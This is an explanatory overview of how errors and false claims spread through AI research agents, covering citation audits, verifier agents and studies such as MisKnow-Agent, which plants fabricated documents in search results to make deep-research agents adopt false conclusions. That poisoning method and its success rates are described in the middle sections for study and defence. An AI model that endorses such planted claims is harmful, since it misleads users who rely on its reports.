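Another approach is not to let the agent decide when to stop. *HALT* (2026) describes a gate that starts from a list of the claims an answer requires. After each search, a model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them a match, a partial match or no match. By default, the agent can stop only when every claim has a match.

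Such a gate could prevent an agent from answering a two-part question after checking only one part, but it probably would not have helped with Brindle and Orison. The required claims would be that the supplier had a current certificate and that its three shipments arrived on time. The ProcurementPulse review makes both claims about Orison, so the gate would open after the first search. A later record of a late Orison shipment could not close it again, because the gate has no label for a contradiction and keeps the best label each claim has received. To catch the error, the gate would have to require the shipment records themselves and reopen the question when one of them conflicts with the answer.

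## False claims that enter early and late in the research

When a new record conflicts with an agent's answer, the agent can't properly compare the two unless it knows where the answer came from. By then it may have only its own notes. Suppose an agent working on the astronaut question opens NASA's biography of Edward White, which calls Gemini 4 a "4-day mission". The agent summarises the page as "Gemini 4 lasted 4 days (NASA biography)", copies "White: 4 days" into a table of flight times, and submits 5,760 minutes. The final figure looks exact, and nothing in it shows that it came from a rounded number in a biography.

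### How a claim loses its origin

Many systems split the research among several agents, which adds steps where false claims can enter. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the company's Research feature worked in June 2025. A lead agent divides up the question and sends the parts to subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. A separate agent adds citations after the report is written, so it could cite a page that agrees with a sentence but isn't where the claim came from. Anthropic compares passing findings through a lead agent to a "game of telephone", and suggests that subagents save their work in files and send back only a reference.

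In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often each step introduces a new error. They ran three open-source systems on 20 report-writing tasks and used GPT-5 mini to compare each agent's output with the material that agent had received. A sentence counted as an error if the material didn't support it or the agent had lost a citation. The table shows the percentage of sampled outputs with an error.

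| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summary of all pages from a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Report chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents handled single pages fairly well but made far more errors when they combined several. Some of the differences come from the models, because AI-Q and MS-Agent use their weaker models for the earlier steps. But TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its notes still had over three times as many errors as its summaries of single pages.

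The most direct remedy was to give the lead agent the original excerpts instead of the research notes. When Hirsch and colleagues did this with AI-Q, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the agent not to use uncited information worked equally well. The gains are only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty in each figure.

Repeated summaries can also change the claim. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through chains of five small models. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset and had no evidence for or against them. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything. In a chain of five different models, 93.5% of the claims still had their original meaning after the first summary and 31.3% after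 the fifth. By then, 28.9% had gained new details and 20.7% contradicted the original.

When the same model wrote all five summaries, 62.7% of the claims kept their meaning to the end. Attaching each claim's source, evidence and support status raised this to 97%. These labels did not verify the claims, so they would have preserved false claims too.

A false number becomes harder to recognise as agents build on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) used four agents that wrote financial analyses in sequence, and altered 346 figures in the first agent's output. In their example, Boeing's costs become $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems. Without the sources, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the first agent's output but only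 50.9% in the last agent's.

Automatic checks after every hand-off left 16.2% of the false figures in the final report, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because the earlier checks could pass on a correction while the final check could only flag an error. The checks also relied on reference figures that an agent searching the web wouldn't have.

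Asking for a figure's origin in the summary also helps. Earlier, GPT-4o recognised weak sourcing but no longer did so when it answered from its own summary. When Jiao and colleagues required summaries to state what a figure was based on, four models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established, but they also failed to present 40 of 384 well-sourced claims as established.

### A planted conclusion for each report

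These studies follow claims from one agent to the next. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) tests whether a false claim persists through a whole research run and becomes a conclusion of the report. The researchers built MisKnow-Agent, a framework that writes misleading documents for the 100 report-writing tasks in DeepResearch Bench.

One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted conclusion is that a new setting in Gaussian 23, supposedly a 2024 release of a chemistry program, solves the problem. The documents also contain invented claims that the setting improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, that a 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis* found it the most reliable method, and that 92% of research groups in the field use it. The researchers checked every task's planted conclusion against authoritative sources and confirmed that it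 was false.

The framework wrote each document in one of four styles (paper, news article, blog or social media post) and attributed it to an institution with high, medium or low authority. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers added them to the search results of two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, but supplied the documents as local files because they couldn't alter its web search.

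A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. Mentioning, quoting or rejecting it did not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports and agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

Without planted documents, none of the reports from the open-source systems reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, 54.7% did, so a single document was usually enough, as in *DRNOISE*. The average peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. Gemini's rate was lower with one document (27%) but reached 54% with three.

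The overall adoption rate is the share of runs that retrieved a planted document multiplied by the share of those runs that adopted its conclusion. The table shows both, in percent, with up to three paper-style documents from high-authority institutions.

| Framework and model | Retrieved a planted document | Adopted it if retrieved | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94 | 80.9 | 76 |
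| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96 | 67.7 | 65 |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97 | 61.9 | 60 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92 | 65.2 | 60 |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72 | 76.4 | 55 |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98 | 51.0 | 50 |

Intern-S1-Pro looks much safer in WebThinker than in DeerFlow mainly because it retrieved the documents less often. Once it had retrieved one, it was almost as likely to adopt its conclusion as in DeerFlow.

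### Style and authority

Documents that looked like academic papers were the most persuasive. The open-source systems adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of runs with papers, 53.0% with blogs, 44.0% with news articles and 37.5% with posts. The institution's authority mattered less, with rates of 61.0% for high authority, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low.

The researchers conclude that style is a stronger cue than institutional authority, but the styles also differed in length. Papers were 1,200 to 2,000 words long and posts were 120 to 300, so papers could include more numbers and more apparent evidence. That extra detail may partly explain the difference between them. For Gemini, institutional authority also had a larger effect than style. Its rate fell by 46 points from high-authority to low-authority institutions, compared with 26 points from papers to posts.

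### When the documents arrived

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied when up to three planted documents first appeared. They put the documents in the first list of search results, made them available to later searches, or added them to the end of the last list, just before the agent wrote its report. The table shows the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| First appearance | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
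|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 53.3 | 27.7 | 40.5 |
| Later searches | 49.7 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
| End of the last search | 83.3 | 87.7 | 85.5 |

False claims in late documents were harder to check because no further searches followed. An agent that read about the Gaussian setting in its first search could still look it up in the program's manual and find no mention of it. If it read about the setting in its last search, it could only compare the claim with the evidence it already had or leave it out.

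Early documents may also have lost influence without the agents checking them. WebThinker compresses what it reads into a memory and writes its report section by section, so a claim can drop out whether or not it is true. DeerFlow passes the retrieved documents on more directly, and it adopted early claims almost twice as often. The low adoption rates for early claims therefore don't prove that the agents recognized them as false. In some of WebThinker's traces, an early false claim stayed in memory and reappeared in the report.

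An early false claim can also do damage by steering the searches that follow. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this by giving agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched small fictional collections. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and the share of its runs that retrieved any evidence against the hypothesis fell by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved such evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no loss of accuracy.

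The two studies found different effects of search rank. In the MisKnow-Agent experiments, agents adopted the false claims 66.2% of the time when the false documents came first in the results and 64.5% when they came last. Xiao and Yu found that placing a wrong document ahead of the right one raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 points in nine of ten models. For the tenth, missing responses left the effect unclear. But their agents could make only three searches or page openings before answering, so the first result probably mattered more than it would in a long research run. When the models received all the evidence in full, without having to search, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

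Opening the right document didn't always prevent the wrong answer. In 193 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol saw the wrong document listed first and then opened the right one, but it still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Opus 5 opened the right document in 58 such runs and never gave the wrong answer.

### Two defences

MisKnow-Agent tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified. The agent had to support any claim that affected the conclusion with a primary source, or with independent sources that did not appear to repeat one another, and to qualify or omit claims with weaker support.

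In the second, another agent running on the same model reviewed the finished report. It listed the important claims and searched for evidence on each. It then kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest. Qualifying or removing claims that lack evidence matters because a web page is unlikely to contradict a software setting that someone has just made up.

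| Defence | Adoption across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt | 37–57% |
| Review | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the prompt and the review worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but not for Intern-S1-Pro, which adopted the false conclusion in 57% of its reports with the prompt alone, 58% with the review alone and 62% with both. The researchers suggest that the reviewing agent, which searched the same results as the first, found the planted documents again and accepted them. If the prompt led the first agent to doubt or omit a claim, the review may have restored it.

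This is plausible, but the difference is only four or five reports in 100 and may be due to chance. All three results for Intern-S1-Pro were also better than its 76% without a defence. The defences may have removed or hedged true claims, but the researchers did not report how many.

### Detecting a false document and using the result

Five models with web search had identified all 5,933 documents as false when asked directly, because the researchers kept only documents that all five rejected. If any model accepted a document as real, the framework rewrote it and tested it again.

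A model that caught only 60% of false documents at the first attempt would still have a perfect record on the ones that remained. So would a model that rejected every document, and the researchers reported no test on true documents. The instructions also favoured rejection by telling the models to label a document false if they could find nothing to confirm its main claim.

The result is still informative because three of the five models also powered the research agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, rejected every document when asked directly, yet endorsed the planted conclusions in 60% to 65% of its reports. The direct question was easier because it covered only one document and warned that some addresses might be forged. Still, a model that can detect a false document when asked may not do so during research. The software should therefore prompt the model to check each important claim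 before the agent relies on it.

### What carries over to short answers

The adoption rates for reports don't predict how often an agent will get a GAIA question wrong. The agent can usually find a reliable source for the answer to a GAIA question, while the planted conclusions often concerned things that don't exist. A report could also succeed in the MisKnow-Agent tests by calling a claim uncertain. On GAIA, an agent that leaves out a doubtful answer scores nothing unless it finds the right one.

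The effect of timing may carry over to GAIA questions, but the evidence is weak. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave agents documents that answered a slightly different question. One GAIA question asks how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009, and the added document gave the number for 2001 to 2009. On 100 GAIA questions, such documents lowered the accuracy of three agents by 5 to 9 percentage points. In a separate test of timing, one of these agents gave the added document's answer 9% of the time when the document came early, 10% when it came midway and 15% when it came late. With 100 questions in each condition, the increase could be due to chance.

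A check for false statements alone would miss a true answer to the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues therefore told GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported and to keep the question's conditions fixed. On another benchmark, these instructions reduced the share of neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points.

Checking each finding before the agent uses it suits short questions well, because a mistake at one step usually carries through to the answer. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. One question in the paper is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. If an agent wrongly names Ronald Reagan as president, its answer will be wrong even if it looks up his wife's birth date and calculates her age correctly. PANINI-DR breaks the question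 into parts and has a separate agent check each finding against its cited evidence. It stores the evidence with the finding so that later steps can return to it.

The system answered 73.3% of 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The best of seven other systems running on the same model answered 57.3%. The structured plan, the stored records and checking the findings all contributed to the system's higher score. But a planted document could pass this check, so the checking agent would also have to check where the document's information came from.

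## Checking that the cited page supports the claim

PANINI-DR's checking agent compares each finding with the evidence cited for it. This comparison can show that a page contains a claim, but not that the claim is true or that anyone else reached it independently. The agent also can't make the comparison if the cited page doesn't exist.

### Four separate questions

Some cited pages don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten older models and agents gave in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't lead to a working page. For 3% to 13% of all links, there was no working page and no copy in the Internet Archive, so the model had probably invented the address, although the archive also lacks some real pages.

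Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three newer models run a link checker and replace bad links, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The checker couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

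A cited page may exist but not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported about 91% vaccine efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 and cited a paper by its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The number belongs to a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Of 4,863 citations from medical research agents, only 0.7% led to no paper. Among the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim according to one judging model, and 10.6% according to another.

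A page can also contain a claim that is false, as the pages that reported United Airlines' "second bankruptcy" did.

Finally, a true claim may have no independent support. Veeva's page on the acne trial correctly reports 90 participants, but it only copies that figure from the registry.

A claim can be true even when the cited page doesn't support it. The vaccine figure, for example, was roughly right even though the cited paper was about eyes.

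### How a citation audit works

Most citation audits cover only the first two questions. They usually follow these steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Set aside sentences that need no citation, such as introductions.
3. Pair each remaining claim with the pages cited for it, and fetch those pages.
4. Have a person or a model judge whether the pages support the claim.
5. Calculate the share of claims or citations with support.

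Each step involves choices that affect the result. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training research agents, scores a claim zero if it needs a citation and has none, while other audits leave such claims out.

Suppose an agent writes five factual sentences about Gemini 4 and lists two sources, NASA's mission page and its biography of Edward White.

| Claim | Cited page | Does the cited page support it? | Does either listed page support it? |
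|---|---|---|---|
| The flight lasted 97 hours and 56 minutes | Biography | No, it gives only "4-day mission" | Yes |
| It made 62 revolutions | Mission page | Yes | Yes |
| White's spacewalk lasted 21 minutes | Biography | Yes | Yes |
| The launch was at 10:15:59 a.m. | None | – | Yes |
| No earlier crewed flight had lasted as long | None | – | No |

Two of the three citations support the claims they are attached to (67%), but only two of the five claims that need support get it from the page cited for them (40%). If support from either listed page is enough, four of the five claims are supported (80%).

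An agent could raise the first figure by citing only the claims it is most sure of, but this would not raise the second. The third does not measure whether the agent attached the right page, so a reader might have to search both pages to find the evidence. The spacewalk claim counts as supported in all three, although the mission page gives 23 minutes.

### Audits of deep-research agents

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these calculations. It uses two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it. In the paper's example, seven statements contain seven citations, and the second grid marks ten pairs of statements and supporting sources. Four pairs appear in both grids. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source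 supports the statement, is therefore 4/7, or 57%. Citation thoroughness, the share of supporting pairs that the text cites, is 4/10, or 40%.

DeepTRACE has eight measures. The table shows the results, in percent, for five deep-research products in August 2025, based on 303 questions. The first two measures apply only to the 168 questions on debated topics.

| Measure | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
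|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that give only one side | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| One-sided answers with the highest confidence rating | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Statements relevant to the question | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Listed sources that the text never cites | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
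| Listed sources needed to cover the supported statements | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 |

GPT-5 did best on most measures, but some of the numbers look odd. Three of its eight results are exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. But only 2.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements per report had any support, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to irrelevant statements. Gemini's citation accuracy is also given as 40.3% in the paper's text, not 50.3%. The judging model's decisions about support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 examples). The results are better evidence that citations were often wrong than of how the products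 ranked.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on writing cited reports and also found many unsupported claims. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts attributed to them only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checked only whether the links worked and the pages were on topic would therefore think most of these reports were better supported than they were.

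When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mixed up facts from different pages as the amount of material grew. This complicates the advice to keep searching after an answer appears, because more evidence also gives the agent more facts to mix up.

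The fall doesn't show that the longer reports were less accurate, since a true claim with the wrong link also fails. The method may also exaggerate the problem. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the agent meant it only for the last one.

### Audits of AI search

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports an early test of a simpler task. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search found every original within the first three results, but the AI tools invented links, cited republished or copied versions, and often guessed when they should have declined to answer.

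More recent audits have focused on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. For the peer-reviewed conference paper *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them.

Most of the unsupported claims (7.0% of all claims) did not appear in any cited page. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. In one case, an overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

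Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but the audit did not cover social media or video pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the software fetched them, so it marked some forecasts as unsupported that may have been correct when Google displayed them. The software also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews and never checked them, so it may have missed some unsupported claims.

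In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and found much weaker support. A classifier labelled 47% of the cited statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. It labelled fewer statements as supported than people did, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, plus or minus about 12 points. Of all statements, 21% were factual but had no citation. Counting those as failures would lower the supported share to about 40%.

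By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims. Their sample included only 74 health overviews, and their searches were much shorter than Agnoli and colleagues' questions, which averaged 44 words. They also accepted support from any page that the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked the page attached to each statement. The Gemini 4 example scores 80% if any cited page counts and 67% if only the attached page does, so the definition of support probably explains some of the gap.

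Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews for accuracy against criteria written by physicians. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the share of supported statements (0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. One possible explanation is that Google's model writes the answer largely from memory and then looks for pages that match, in which case citations would be weak evidence of where the answer came from.

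### Checking claims against the wider literature

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that support from a cited page is too weak a test for a research report, because the page may be outdated, disputed or selected to suit the conclusion. Many claims also combine several papers and have no citation. The paper proposes checking each claim against the wider literature, including work the report does not cite.

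Testing this approach required claims with reliable labels, which were hard to get. PhD-level specialists checked reports in their own fields, not knowing which claims had known answers. They labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. In the test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained a deliberate error, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Most of the specialists' mistakes must therefore have been accepting false claims that sounded plausible.

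Huang and colleagues then made the labels open to revision, using a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. Experts label each claim and give their reasons.
2. A checking agent labels the same claims. Where it disagrees, it submits its own label with evidence.
3. An expert compares the two arguments and keeps the stronger one.
4. The accepted changes form a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the agent receive a score.

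After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the labels for the hidden claims were 90.9% accurate. Experts corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing an agent's argument, and an agent misled them on only 2.8%. The expert and the agent were both wrong on 11.2%. Experts review only disagreements, so such an error remains until another agent challenges it.

The team's checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details. Running on GPT-4.1, it matched the final labels on 83.4% of claims, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative on the same model. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%. The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval because two versions of it proposed changes to the labels.

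Checking the literature this thoroughly is expensive. With GPT-4.1, the agent cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The benchmark required more than 400 hours of expert work, about two-thirds of it on the first round of labels.

### Linking each claim to a passage

To check a report, a reader first has to find the evidence for each sentence, which can take longer than reading the report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should record this evidence as they write. An ordinary trace may show that an agent opened a page, but not which passage it relied on or whether that passage supported the claim.

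The proposed record links each claim to a passage and labels how the two relate, including any conflict. An entry for Gemini 4 might read "97 hours 56 minutes; NASA mission page, duration line; supports. White's biography: '4-day mission', probably rounded". The proposed criteria for judging such records are how many claims have links, whether the links are correct, whether conflicts are visible and how much effort a reader needs to check them.

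Hirsch and colleagues show how these links could help developers. They reconstructed the path of each error in AI-Q's final reports and found that 84.7% came from the lead agent. About 31% of those were claims that the agent's material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or citing too few. Many of the errors therefore called for better record-keeping rather than more research. The reconstruction matched human judgments on only 76% of sampled sentences, which is a reason to save the links during the run instead.

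To keep such a record, the agent has to store more text and check passages while it writes, which takes extra model calls. A wrong label can also mislead later steps, as it did when Jiao and colleagues gave models notes that described copied sources as independent. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the full chain from claim to citation, passage and source reliability, so it is hard to say how much a complete record would improve an agent's work.

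### Auditing a GAIA answer

A GAIA answer such as "White; 5876" has no citation to check. The nearest evidence on how often a correct short answer lacks support comes from a test for the *New York Times*, in which the AI start-up Oumi ran short factual questions through Google's AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

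Google objected that the study had "serious holes". The standard was also strict: an answer failed if its links "did not completely support" the information, according to the Miami Herald's reprint of the newspaper's article. An overview could therefore give the right answer with good evidence and still fail because an additional detail was unsupported.

An auditor of a GAIA run has to request a source list separately or recover one from the trace. A requested list is easier to read, but an agent that writes it after answering may search for pages that agree with the answer and list those. The trace shows which pages the agent opened before it first wrote the answer. Opening a page doesn't prove the agent used it, so the auditor still has to find the supporting passage and check whether the agent's notes repeat it.

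The list should also include a source for each fact used to reach the answer and the calculation that connects those facts. The agent had to convert the flight time on NASA's mission page to minutes, so an audit that searched the page for "5,876" would wrongly mark the answer as unsupported. An audit that checked only the duration would not catch an agent that had chosen the wrong astronaut group.

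Even then, the agent may cite the wrong version of a page, such as today's Wikipedia article for the ice cream question. It may also read the correct version but link to the live article, where an auditor may find a different number. Linking to the dated version avoids both problems. If the page is a copy, as Veeva's is, the list should also name the original so that nobody counts the two as separate evidence.

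## Having a second agent check the answer

Auditing a run by hand takes a long time, so some developers give the job to another agent. A verifier is a model or agent that accepts or rejects another agent's answer. It doesn't have the answer key, so it has to rely on the trace, its own searches or both.

DeepVerifier, which Wan and colleagues built around their classification of 555 errors, uses both. It reads a summary of the trace, looks up a few doubtful points, and, if the answer seems wrong, sends it back to the agent.

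### How DeepVerifier works

Suppose an agent has answered the astronaut question with "White; 5,760", based on the rounded flight time in NASA's biography of White. DeepVerifier might handle this answer as follows:

1. A model summarises the trace step by step, listing each source the agent visited and what it found there. One entry might read "NASA biography of White: Gemini 4 was a 4-day mission".
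2. The model compares the summary with the list of known errors and notes any suspicious steps. Here it might note that the agent calculated an exact number of minutes from a biography, and label this as reliance on a secondary source.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions, each with a named source and a yes-or-no answer. For example, "NASA's Gemini IV mission page: did the flight last exactly 96 hours?"
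4. A research agent looks up each answer. In this case, it would reply that the flight lasted 97 hours, 56 minutes and 12 seconds.
5. A judge reads the summary, the suspected errors and the new answers. It scores the original answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct), and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection.
6. After a rejection, the system writes a short reflection and up to three instructions, such as "Take the duration from the mission page and convert it to minutes". It may also suggest the correct answer if it has found one. The agent then tries again.

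The loop ends when the verifier accepts an answer or the agent runs out of retries. Wan and colleagues ran it for up to ten rounds.

The collected traces averaged 8.2 million tokens (short pieces of text), far more than a model could read at once, so the process starts by summarizing them. The research agent in step 4 receives only one source and one question, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence how it reads the page.

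A summary that leaves out details can also hide errors from the verifier. If the agent had mistaken Bean for the smaller astronaut, the summary might mention only that the picture shows Conrad and Bean, giving the verifier no reason to look at the picture again. The answer also depends on eight links, so three questions can cover only those that look most doubtful.

### Why narrow questions work better

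A verifier could instead solve the whole task again and compare the answers. Wan and colleagues found that a verifier without narrow questions to answer tended to do this and was then vulnerable to the same reasoning errors as the original agent. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of research agents, adds that a second full solution can introduce a new chain of errors. A disagreement between the two answers also doesn't show where either went wrong.

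In Apodex, a verifier receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet. It doesn't receive the first agent's full trace, because a verifier that reads the whole trace can easily adopt that agent's assumptions.

Checking an answer can also take much less work than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that the model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer to a BrowseComp question and 18 to check it. The difference was smaller on easier benchmarks.

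*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested whether a model judges better when given a narrower task. gpt-oss-120b judged either a whole solution to a difficult problem or one proposed error in it. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad. The test used worked solutions rather than answers from web pages, and the method helps only if something first proposes the right error to check.

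### What DeepVerifier catches

Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier on GAIA-Web, the GAIA questions that require browsing. Their usual agent produced the answers, and both it and the verifier ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested a version of the verifier that couldn't look anything up and another that had no narrow questions.

Precision of rejection is the share of rejected answers that were wrong. Recall of rejection is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected. Accuracy is the share of all answers that the verifier judged correctly.

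| Version | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 10 | 75.0% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| Without lookups | 6 | 0 | 100% | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| Without narrow questions | 20 | 3 | 87.0% | 47.6% | 72.2% |

Wan and colleagues published only percentages, so the counts here are reconstructed. All nine percentages are consistent with 90 answers, 42 of them wrong. On these counts, the full system flagged 40 answers as wrong, 30 of them correctly, and accepted 38 right answers. Its precision is therefore 30/40, its recall 30/42, and its accuracy (30 + 38)/90.

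The version without lookups never rejected a correct answer, but it caught little beyond obvious failures, such as runs where a command failed. It missed answers that relied on secondary sources or invented facts, which look plausible in a trace.

With narrow questions, the verifier caught ten more wrong answers but also rejected seven more right ones. The full system therefore judged only three more answers correctly than the version without narrow questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

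The benefit is clearer among accepted answers alone. Without a verifier, 48 of the 90 answers (53%) were right. The full system accepted 50 answers, of which 38 (76%) were right. Without narrow questions, it accepted 67, of which 45 (67%) were right.

DeepVerifier may do worse with other agents. Its checklist came from mistakes this same agent and model made on a different benchmark, and another agent may make mistakes that aren't on the list.

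### What happens when the agent tries again

Wan and colleagues then let the agent use the feedback. The table shows its accuracy, in percent.

| Model and questions | No feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all 165 public GAIA questions | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GAIA-Web only | 52 | 63.5 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1, all public GAIA questions | 29.5 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
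| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, XBench-DeepSearch | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BrowseComp | 5 | 10 | 9 |

With Claude on GAIA, accuracy peaked around the fourth round. At first, the agent corrected many of the wrong answers that the verifier sent back, but it soon corrected few because only harder questions remained. The verifier also kept rejecting some right answers, which the agent could replace with wrong ones when it retried.

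In an invented example, the second agent might send back 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones in an early round. If the first agent corrects nine of the wrong answers and spoils two of the right ones, the number of right answers rises by seven. In a later round, the second agent might send back 18 wrong answers and five right ones. If the first agent corrects none and spoils one, the number of right answers falls by one.

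The exact round in which accuracy peaks probably doesn't mean much. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy peaked at 47% in the second round and was back at 41% in the third. A developer also can't know in advance which round will be best, so the result after ten rounds is a fairer estimate of the gain than the peak.

More rounds can't correct a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted, because acceptance ends the loop. In the GAIA-Web test, the verifier had accepted 12 of the 42 answers that were wrong after the first check.

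### Training models to check

Smaller models gain less from feedback unless they are trained to use it. Wan and colleagues used DeepVerifier to check 400 answers from WebAggregatorQA and kept a balanced set of its correct acceptances and rejections. They turned these into 4,646 training examples, mixed them with the agent's existing training data, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the result.

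Feedback raised GAIA accuracy from about 26.7% to 32.2% for the model trained with verification examples. A model trained only on the existing data gained 2.6 points, and the original Qwen3-8B hardly improved. The difference between the two trained models' gains is about five questions out of 165, which is weak evidence that the verification examples helped.

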